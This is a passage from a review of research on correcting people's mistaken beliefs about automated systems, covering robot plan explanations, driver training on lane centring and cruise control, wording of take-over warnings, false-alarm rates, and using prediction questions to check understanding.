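Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, with three attempts at each. The explanations were always correct when the robot had not located the object, and correct 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a dictionary of these names raised the 79% to 92%. Suggestions for fixing the problem were right 78% of the time. A model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

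The method works only if the user notices a problem and asks about it. The Air Inter crew never questioned their descent, so a system that gives explanations only on request would have given them none. The method also lets a mistaken user overwrite a correct record. The researchers graded the explanations without testing them on users, so the percentages don't show whether anyone's belief changed.

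Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, address what to mention first. Their robot gives priority to the parts of its plan that best separate it from the other plans the user considers possible. For a statement *o*, the score is:

log P(*o* | true plan) − log(average of P(*o* | plan) over the plans the user considers possible)

In one example, a warehouse robot has to collect two objects and leave through one of three doors. The message "I will navigate to the central corridor" scores low because it fits nearly every plan. "I will grab a red circle" rules out many plans, so the robot says it first. By the same reasoning, an autopilot should display "3,300 feet per minute" before "descending", because the aircraft would descend in either mode.

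Ten people each worked through 12 such scenarios, reading the plan one statement at a time and trying to pick the robot's goal from three options. When the most informative statements came first, they were right 85% of the time after about two statements. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot described it in order. They reached the right answer significantly earlier with the most informative statements first than with the backward (p = 0.04) or forward order (p = 0.0014).

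Persiani and Hellström assume that the user knows exactly how the robot works and is unsure only about its goal and starting situation. This assumption fits a pilot who understands both descent modes but has lost track of which is active. It doesn't fit the driver in the table, who is wrong about what steering does.

### What training changed

Training is the usual remedy for that kind of mistake. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, tested it in two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. In each experiment, 60 drivers learned about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and partial automation. They took the same knowledge test before and after training, then drove in a simulator. When they thought a function had reached its limits, they had to respond, usually by switching it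 off.

| | Training compared | Effect on knowledge | Effect on decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | A video alone, with added warnings about overtrust and distraction, or with corrections to the first test | Corrections helped most: scores on adaptive cruise control rose by 29 percentage points, compared with 12 for the video alone | None found: 68% to 72% correct in each group |
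| Second experiment | A video or a real car, with a demonstration or practice | The real car helped more than the video | None found |

The 29-point gain probably overstates how much the drivers' understanding improved. The corrections gave them the answers to questions they would see again about an hour later, and this group had also started with the lowest scores.

The finding about decisions should also be read cautiously, because neither experiment had an untrained group and training of any kind may have helped compared with none. In the first experiment, the functions also kept working perfectly in fog and dark tunnels. Some drivers said afterwards that they had left the functions on because nothing seemed wrong, which is reasonable and doesn't prove that they had forgotten the lesson.

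The second experiment gives clearer evidence of a false belief persisting after training. There were 28 collisions in 540 trials, and 12 of them happened on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control on. Some of these drivers apparently relied on it to slow down for the curve, even though it could not do so and the training had covered its limitations. This may be another case of inert knowledge, similar to when pilots can handle an emergency they have practised but fail to recognise it in a different setting.

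### A message for a driver who thinks lane centring is on

Suppose the driver in the earlier table is now past the truck at 70 mph and relaxes their grip. Lane centring is off, speed control is on, and nobody is steering. These are some messages the car could display:

| Message | What the driver may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Lane centring unavailable" | The car can't offer it on some road ahead, or there is a fault that will clear by itself |
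| "Lane centring off" | It is off, but will come back once the car is in the middle of the lane |
| "Steer now. Lane centring is OFF." | I have to steer, though I don't know why it stopped |
| "Steer now. Lane centring is OFF. Your steering turned it off." | I have to steer, and this will happen again when I move over for a truck |

"Unavailable" is a poor word here because it describes whether the driver could use lane centring, while the driver's mistake is about whether it is on. It would also be false in this car, since the driver could switch lane centring back on at once. The word includes no cause or instruction, so a driver who thinks the car is steering could read it and do nothing.

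The order matters because the driver has so little time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. At 70 mph (31 metres per second), a car pointing one degree off course moves sideways at about 0.55 metres per second and reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. The driver may have time to take in a sound and the words "Steer now", but not a full explanation.

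The car can wait until the driver is steering to explain the cause. It could then add, "Speed control is still on. Press the lane centring button to restart lane centring." The reminder about speed control is for drivers who think that steering also gives them control of the speed, as many did in the 2024 survey by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues.

Nobody has tested this exact message. The closest evidence is from Czupi and Shi, who added "Please drive yourself!" to a take-over request and "Hands on the steering wheel!" to a hands-on warning. All 19 people who saw these words understood both messages. Of the 18 who didn't see them, one misunderstood the request and two misunderstood the warning, but these numbers are too small to show that the words prevented misunderstandings.

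### False alarms, overload and new mistakes

A system that warns only operators who seem confused will often be wrong, because most operators aren't confused at any given moment. Suppose pilots are wrong about the mode after 10 of every 1,000 mode changes. Software that detects 90% of these cases, but also warns after 5% of the other changes, would produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Pilots would soon stop paying attention to the warnings, as they would with needless questions.

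Announcing every mode change avoids false alarms but overloads the pilot. Pilots in the study by Björklund and colleagues each had about 35 mode changes on short simulated flights, and most of the changes would have needed no response. A designer could limit sounds to changes that the pilot did not command and that affect what the aircraft will do next, such as the change to HOLD on Asiana 214. That rule would still not alert a pilot who commanded a change but misunderstood it.

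A short explanation can also replace one false belief with another. In the Delft study, the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" led more people to answer that the driver was doing all the steering, although the car was helping. Kim and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it may encourage drivers to steer actively. It is the safer mistake, but the belief is still false. "Your steering turned it off" has a similar weakness, because a driver could apply it to a borrowed Ford, where it may be false. Adding "in this car" would help, but it would make the message longer.

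### Asking for a prediction

Many systems have the operator press a button to confirm a message, but pressing it doesn't show that the operator's belief about the system has changed. To check, a researcher or instructor can ask what the system will do next, choosing a question that someone with the old belief would answer differently from someone with the new one. For the driver in the example, a good question is, "If you let go of the wheel now, what will the car do?"

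Suppose a message corrects the belief of half the drivers who see it. If 95% of the corrected drivers and 90% of the others press "OK", a driver who presses it has a 51% chance of holding the right belief, up from 50%. Now suppose that 95% of the corrected drivers answer the question about the wheel correctly, compared with 30% of the others, who are guessing. A correct answer raises the chance from 50% to 76%. A second correct answer, to a different question that is equally hard to guess, raises it to 91%.

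The second question should be about a later occasion, such as what lane centring will do after the driver moves over for a cyclist tomorrow. A driver who has learned only that lane centring is off can answer the first question but not this one. Researchers should also ask the same questions of drivers who saw no message, because a question about the wheel alone may make someone check the dashboard.

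Drivers should not have to answer questions while the car is drifting out of its lane, so these questions belong in simulators, on test tracks and in parked cars. On the road, the system has to infer what the driver understands from what they do next. A driver who takes the wheel after "Steer now" may only be following the instruction, but one who moves over for the next truck and then restarts lane centring without a prompt has probably learned the rule.

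Pilots could include predictions in their normal callouts, because reading out a mode label doesn't show that a pilot knows what the aircraft will do next. For example, a pilot could say "VNAV ALT, so it won't start down by itself." If the prediction is wrong, the other pilot can correct it before the aircraft reaches the descent point.
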